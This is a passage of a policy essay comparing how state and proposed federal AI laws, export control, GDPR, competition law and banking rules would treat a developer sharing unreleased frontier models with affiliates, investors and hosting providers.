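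A test based on use would give the same result in April and May. The EU's Digital Services Act already imposes a duty of this kind by requiring very large platforms to assess the systemic risks of their recommendation systems, whoever built them. X had this duty both before and after it joined xAI. In January 2026 the European Commission extended an investigation of X to cover its switch to a Grok-based recommendation system.

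A good defence of ownership tests is that the merged group takes on the internal-use duties itself. xAI must send California confidential summaries on a recurring basis, whereas a transparency report is due once per model. Delaney and colleagues point out that frameworks for external deployment may miss some of the risks of internal use, so the state could learn things from these summaries that it wouldn't learn from a transparency report. The group's size also brings duties, because SpaceX's 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion makes xAI a large frontier developer however little Grok earns.

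How much this replaces depends on what the affiliate does with the model:

| Use after the merger | What the internal-use duties replace | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's engineers write software with an unreleased model | Much of the state's information about catastrophic risk, if xAI treats their work as its own internal use | The public report before release |
| X ranks posts with a model that nobody else can use | Very little | Public notice that the model exists and what it is for |

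The duties do little about X's feed because they cover only catastrophic risk. In California, that means a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that quietly favoured one political party in the feeds of 550 million people would not normally count as a catastrophic risk. The transparency report wouldn't reveal such a bias, but researchers should at least be able to learn from its section on intended uses that the model ranks posts.

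The reply also depends on xAI counting its affiliates' work as internal use. The law is unclear on whether such work qualifies, and nothing in the June framework indicates that xAI counts it that way.

A use test could cover too much, because almost all internal work eventually affects outsiders. Google's AI-designed scheduling rule, for example, affects customers who rent its computers. A workable rule would need a narrower trigger, such as a model's output reaching many outsiders without staff checking it first. X's feed would meet that condition, but the work of Tesla's engineers would not if they reviewed the code before it went into cars. A simpler rule could cover those engineers by requiring the report whenever staff outside the developer's own legal entity start ordinary work with a model, whoever owns their employer.

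## Export control, data protection and proposed AI laws: other ways to draw the line

A rule based on the user's legal entity, regardless of who owns it, would resemble European data protection law. Export control and competition law also have established ways of handling transfers within a corporate group, but they set the boundary differently. Lawmakers could copy any of these approaches for AI, and several recent proposals differ on what should trigger a developer's duties.

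### Export control and the location of the weights

Under the US Export Administration Regulations, sending an item out of the United States is an export, even if the recipient belongs to the same company. If developer A copies its model's weights from California to a subsidiary in Dublin, or even to a branch there that is not a separate legal entity, A has exported them. A needs a licence only if the regulations restrict that item for that destination, recipient or use.

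Releasing restricted technology to a foreign national in the United States can count as an export to that person's country, even if the technology never leaves the United States. This is known as a "deemed export". A company may therefore need a licence before a foreign engineer in its San Francisco office opens a file that an American colleague can read without one. Permanent residents are exempt, and some restrictions, including several on advanced chip technology, don't apply to deemed exports.

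In January 2025 the Commerce Department's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* first added model weights to the department's control list. The rule covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in California. Broadly, developers could send such weights without a licence to recipients in 18 allied countries, if the recipient's ultimate parent was also based in one of those countries or in the United States. Those countries included Ireland but not India. A's subsidiary in Dublin would have qualified because of where it and its parent were based, not because it belonged to A's group.

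The department announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it.

Remote use is harder to classify. For years, the department's guidance treated running software on an American server for a user abroad as a service rather than an export of the software, as long as the user received no copy. Under that guidance, B's engineers in Dublin could send requests to a model in California without A exporting the weights, although some of the answers might be restricted technology.

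The department may take a broader view of what counts as an export. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic's customers normally send requests and never receive the weights, so the department was apparently willing to use export controls to restrict access to models as well as transfers of their weights. If access from abroad is enough to count as an export, a login for A's Irish subsidiary is as much an export as a login for an Irish customer.

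China's commerce ministry proposed a narrower test in October 2026. Its draft controls on 23 AI technologies would apply to deploying restricted models overseas, but not to access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They would probably cover a Chinese developer that copied a restricted model to its Singapore subsidiary's servers, but probably not one that kept the model in China and gave the subsidiary's staff access through an interface.

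An AI law that copied export control would treat B, the sister company, and C, the investor, alike, because both can be recipients abroad. It would also cover D, the host, if D ran the model in a foreign data centre. Encrypted storage might be exempt, since the US regulations exclude some end-to-end encrypted files from the definition of an export.

The main drawback is that location is a poor guide to who can use a model. A could give an unreleased model to every American engineer at B and C without exporting anything, but might need a licence for a foreign backup server that only its own staff could use. Under a rule like China's draft, a group could also avoid the restriction by keeping the weights in its home country and letting its foreign staff send requests.

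### Data protection and the separate company

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places its main duties on the "controller", the person or body that decides why and how to use personal data. A "processor" handles the data on the controller's behalf. Each company in a group is assessed separately, so one may be the controller and another the processor.

Unlike California's law, the GDPR defines "third party". The term covers everyone except the person the data is about, the controller, the processor, and people authorised to handle the data under the direct authority of either, with no exception for affiliates. In its *Guidelines 07/2020*, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, gives the example of a parent company that asks its subsidiaries for employee data to produce group-wide statistics. The parent is a third party even though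 it owns them.

If A gives B personal data for B's own products, B needs its own legal basis for using the data, such as consent or a legitimate interest. The GDPR recognises that companies in a group may have a legitimate interest in sharing customer or employee data for internal administration. This helps B justify some uses but doesn't exempt B from the rules. Sending the data outside the EU requires further safeguards, even within the group.

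These rules can apply to a model as well as to the data used to train it. In December 2024 the board concluded that a model trained on personal data does not always count as anonymous. If someone could extract that data from A's weights, sending B a copy of the weights might itself be a transfer of personal data.

The same approach would work fairly well for access to unreleased models. A contractor working under A's direct authority would be inside, even if a staffing firm paid the contractor's salary. D would also be inside while it ran the model only on A's instructions, but would become an outsider if it used the model for its own purposes. B and C would be third parties when they wrote software for their own products. These results match the most natural reading of California's law, but under the GDPR they follow from a definition, with no need to argue about what "copying" means.

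The drawback would be a lot of paperwork about ordinary office software. If B's help desk used A's unreleased model only to sort requests for new passwords, A might have to publish the same report as if B were using it to design weapons. An exemption for routine administration would help, but companies would then argue about what counted as routine.

The GDPR treats companies in a group as separate, except when setting fines. The maximum fine for the most serious violations is 4 percent of the worldwide turnover of the whole "undertaking", in the sense used in competition law. In 2021 the Irish regulator fined WhatsApp €225 million, partly for not explaining clearly how it shared data with other Facebook companies. The European board required the regulator to take the whole group's turnover into account. An AI law could likewise treat affiliates as separate companies when requiring them to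 disclose what they share with each other, but consider the whole group's turnover when setting fines.

### Competition law and the economic unit

EU competition law bans agreements between undertakings that restrict competition, so an agreement between companies in the same undertaking doesn't break the ban. The pen maker Parker had forbidden its subsidiaries to sell to customers in other member states. In 1996, the Court of Justice found no illegal agreement, because Parker owned and fully controlled the subsidiaries, which had no real freedom to act on their own.

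This approach also creates shared liability. If a parent owns all or nearly all of a subsidiary, the Court presumes that the parent has a decisive influence over it. The European Commission can then fine the parent for the subsidiary's part in a cartel unless the parent proves that the subsidiary acted independently. The Court confirmed this in a 2009 case involving the chemicals company Akzo Nobel.

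Under an AI law built this way, A could give B the model without this counting as deployment, but the group would be responsible for what B did with it. No one could then argue, as they can under the state laws, that B's work is neither deployment nor internal use. For wholly owned companies, the presumption would also spare the regulator from proving how the group makes decisions.

C would probably remain outside, because owning 25 percent of the shares creates no such presumption. The Commission could still use evidence about board seats, vetoes and daily management to show that C directed A. For example, Goldman Sachs had to share liability for a cable maker's fine, including for a period after its stake had fallen below half, because it still had considerable power over the board. D would be outside because it is an ordinary supplier.

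This evidence takes time to collect and is easy to dispute, so a regulator might still be arguing about control when the developer releases the model. Isomorphic Labs would be a difficult case now that outside investors own part of it. The approach would also let a group as large as Alphabet share an unreleased model with all its wholly owned companies without telling anyone, unless the law had separate rules for internal use.

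### Custody in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. The bill would require developers of advanced AI systems to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, and would bar them from deploying a system unless they do.

The bill defines deploying a system as releasing it, selling it or otherwise providing access to it "outside the custody of the developer". It doesn't define custody, but the better reading is that the people who receive access must be outside A. Custody usually means possession, which fits a copy of the weights better than a login. But if the weights had to leave A's possession, a chatbot that millions of people used on A's servers would never count as deployed. Congress is unlikely to want that result, since the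 definition includes providing access.

This leaves B's position as unclear as it is in California. A parent that can order A to hand over the weights arguably shares custody of them, and B might share custody too if the parent runs the group's computers as one system. D is also a problem because the weights are physically on its machines. A could argue that it keeps custody as long as it holds the encryption keys and can have the files deleted. On a strict reading, though, A might deploy its system just by renting computers.

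The bill defines "developer" more broadly than the state laws do. The term includes anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an advanced system for use in commerce. If C substantially retrains A's model for its own services, C becomes a developer even if it uses little computing power. In California, C would probably not have a frontier developer's duties.

Every covered developer must take part in the programme and hand over code, training data and weights if the Secretary of Energy asks for them. The fine of at least $1 million a day applies to any developer that refuses to do either, even if it has deployed nothing. Kwon and Casper therefore go too far in concluding that the bill has no means of enforcement against a system that never leaves the developer. Deploying a system while in breach of those duties is a further violation with the same fine.

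Their point about detection is more convincing. The department can ask for materials only if it knows which companies to ask, and there may be no outward sign of a system used entirely inside a group. A could break the law for years before an employee reported it or the company released the model. A group could also write contracts declaring that A keeps custody of every copy, wherever it is, and the government would then have to prove otherwise.

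### The federal bills of 2026

Representative Jay Obernolte and several colleagues from both parties proposed the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines "deploy" as California's law does, but limits the definition to interstate or foreign commerce. Like California's law, it doesn't define "third party".

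The bill uses "affiliate" in its size thresholds but defines it to cover only companies that control each other, or share an owner, "through an intermediary". The usual American definition also covers direct control. Under a literal reading of the bill, SpaceX would be an affiliate of xAI because it owns xAI through a holding company, but a parent that owned its developer directly would not be an affiliate. This is most likely a drafting mistake, though it could affect which developers count as large.

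The bill would nevertheless close some of the gaps in the state laws:

- A developer could delay publishing its transparency report if it deployed a model under confidentiality obligations for security or national security reasons. The Commerce Department would still have to receive the report before or at the time of that deployment.
- Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights would be a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt. A would have to report a theft by one of D's employees within 72 hours of learning enough to believe it had happened.
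- A very large developer would have to hire a licensed organisation to assess its safety measures, including for internal use. The assessor would have access to staff and records and would report to the government at least every six months.

The option to delay publication would answer part of the objection to treating affiliates as third parties. A could give B an unreleased model without competitors finding out, and the government would still know. But the option covers only secrecy for security reasons, so A couldn't use it just to surprise the market.

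By December, Congress had stricter proposals to consider. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with two newer bills, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so the meaning of "third party" under California and New York law would still matter.

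The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Since A's staff usually use a model first, the test would normally come before B or C received it. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law, which Hashim and colleagues consider far too slow.

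Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model, which would give companies more reason to classify access as internal. Suppose the government refused to approve A's model because it was too good at cyberattacks. If giving the model to B did not count as a release, thousands of B's engineers could keep using a model the government considered too dangerous to release.

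| Bill and trigger | B, sister company | C, investor with a licence | D, host | A likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act: access outside the developer's custody | Unclear | Covered; also a developer if it substantially modifies the model | Unclear, because it holds the machines | Disputes over contracts that assign custody |
| FRONTIER Act, July text: access for a third party | Probably covered | Covered, unless it is mainly testing | Probably not covered while it only hosts | Reports on routine software shared within a group |
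| SAFE draft: internal or external deployment | Test normally comes first, whether B is inside or outside | Same | No separate trigger if it only hosts | Delays to ordinary work inside the developer |
| MONITOR Act: release | Depends on whether a transfer within the group is a release | Probably covered | Probably not covered while it only hosts | A stronger reason to keep models inside the group |

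Requiring testing before internal deployment solves more of the affiliate problem than the other triggers do, but, like the EU's research exemption, it creates a dispute about when development ends. A could describe its staff's ordinary work as "testing" for several months and give B access under the same label.

### Regulating the developer as a company

In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose entity-based regulation, which would base a company's duties on the scale of its AI development. The threshold could be a level of yearly spending on AI research. Once a company passed it, the rules could cover its security, internal use of AI and decision-making, whether or not it planned to release a new model.

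Part of the argument is that many risks come from how a company operates. For example, weak controls on employees' access could endanger every model a developer has, and one model may help to build the next. A threshold based on a single training run can also miss a company that makes a smaller model much more capable by other means. The main objection is that a small company might build something dangerous without spending enough to come under the rules.

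Under this approach, A would have to manage the risks of giving B, C or D access even if they were not third parties. C would also have duties of its own if it spent enough on AI to qualify. For example, a law could require a company like Microsoft to assess every frontier model it used, including OpenAI's, instead of only the models it trained.

The law would still need a rule for corporate groups. It could count affiliates' spending together, as the state laws do with revenue, but A could still have an independent partner pay for some of the work unless the law also counted spending on A's behalf.

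Under American rules for bank holding companies, an investor controls a bank if it has at least 25 percent of any class of voting shares. If the same rule applied to AI developers, C would control A and become its affiliate, provided its shares carried votes. C could avoid this by selling a few shares to bring its stake down to 24.9 percent, and it could still keep its licence.

Banking law also restricts some dealings within a group. A bank's loans to any one affiliate, together with certain other transactions, generally may not exceed 10 percent of the bank's capital, or 20 percent for all affiliates combined. The limits are meant to stop a group from using a protected bank to support its riskier businesses. An AI law could likewise let B use A's model but limit the number of users or ban transfers of the weights. This would address the risk of access within a group without treating A and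 B as unrelated.

### Rules based on use, computing power or named people

Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a system does instead of how its developer describes it. The duties might apply once an organisation relied on the system for consequential work, gave it access to sensitive infrastructure or ran it with reduced safeguards. They don't discuss affiliates, but the approach could cover B and C without regulators having to decide whether either was a third party. D would be covered only if it used the model for its own work or, possibly, if the model could control its data centres, since these might count as sensitive infrastructure.

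A regulator would have trouble checking these facts from outside. A might claim that B's engineers could easily manage without the model, and B would have an incentive to agree. Kwon and Casper therefore also consider a limit on inference compute, the computing power used to run a model after training. This limit would count all the work the model did, regardless of who sent the requests.

Suppose the law required an assessment once a model had used 10^24 operations to answer requests. If the model needed 2 × 10^11 operations for each token (a word or part of a word), it would reach the limit after 5 trillion tokens. Five thousand engineers at A, each using 10 million tokens a day, would reach it in 100 days. If another five thousand at B used the model as much, A would have to carry out the assessment after 50 days. B's legal status would make no difference. D's records of how many chips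 A had rented could help a regulator check the total.

This is easier to measure than reliance, but it reflects the amount of use, not the danger. Ten people could design a cyberweapon long before the model reached the limit, while a group might reach it by summarising millions of meetings. Developers often make several versions of a model for internal use. Unless the law counted use of all versions together, a group could stay below the limit by giving each company a slightly different one.

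Enforcement could rely on the developer's need to sell models later. One of Kwon and Casper's options is to forbid external deployment until a company has complied with the rules on internal use. If A planned to sell the model in June, that would give it a good reason to disclose B's access. The option would have little effect on a model like the one in X's feed, which a group might never intend to sell.

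*AI Behind Closed Doors* recommends that companies set each person's level of access according to what that person needs, perhaps requiring security clearance for the most sensitive systems. Before deploying a system internally, companies would give selected staff and government agencies a document describing its capabilities and safeguards. The primer addresses these recommendations to AI companies, but a law could require the same measures.

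In the United States, a laboratory that works with the most dangerous pathogens must register with the government, and its staff must pass individual security checks before they can handle the material. Under a similar rule for AI, one of B's engineers might qualify for access while a salesperson at A did not. C's engineers would also need approval, as would any of D's technicians who could access readable weights. This would work well for a dangerous model with a few hundred users. It would be hard to maintain for a coding assistant used by every engineer in a large group, because some of them would change jobs or projects every week.
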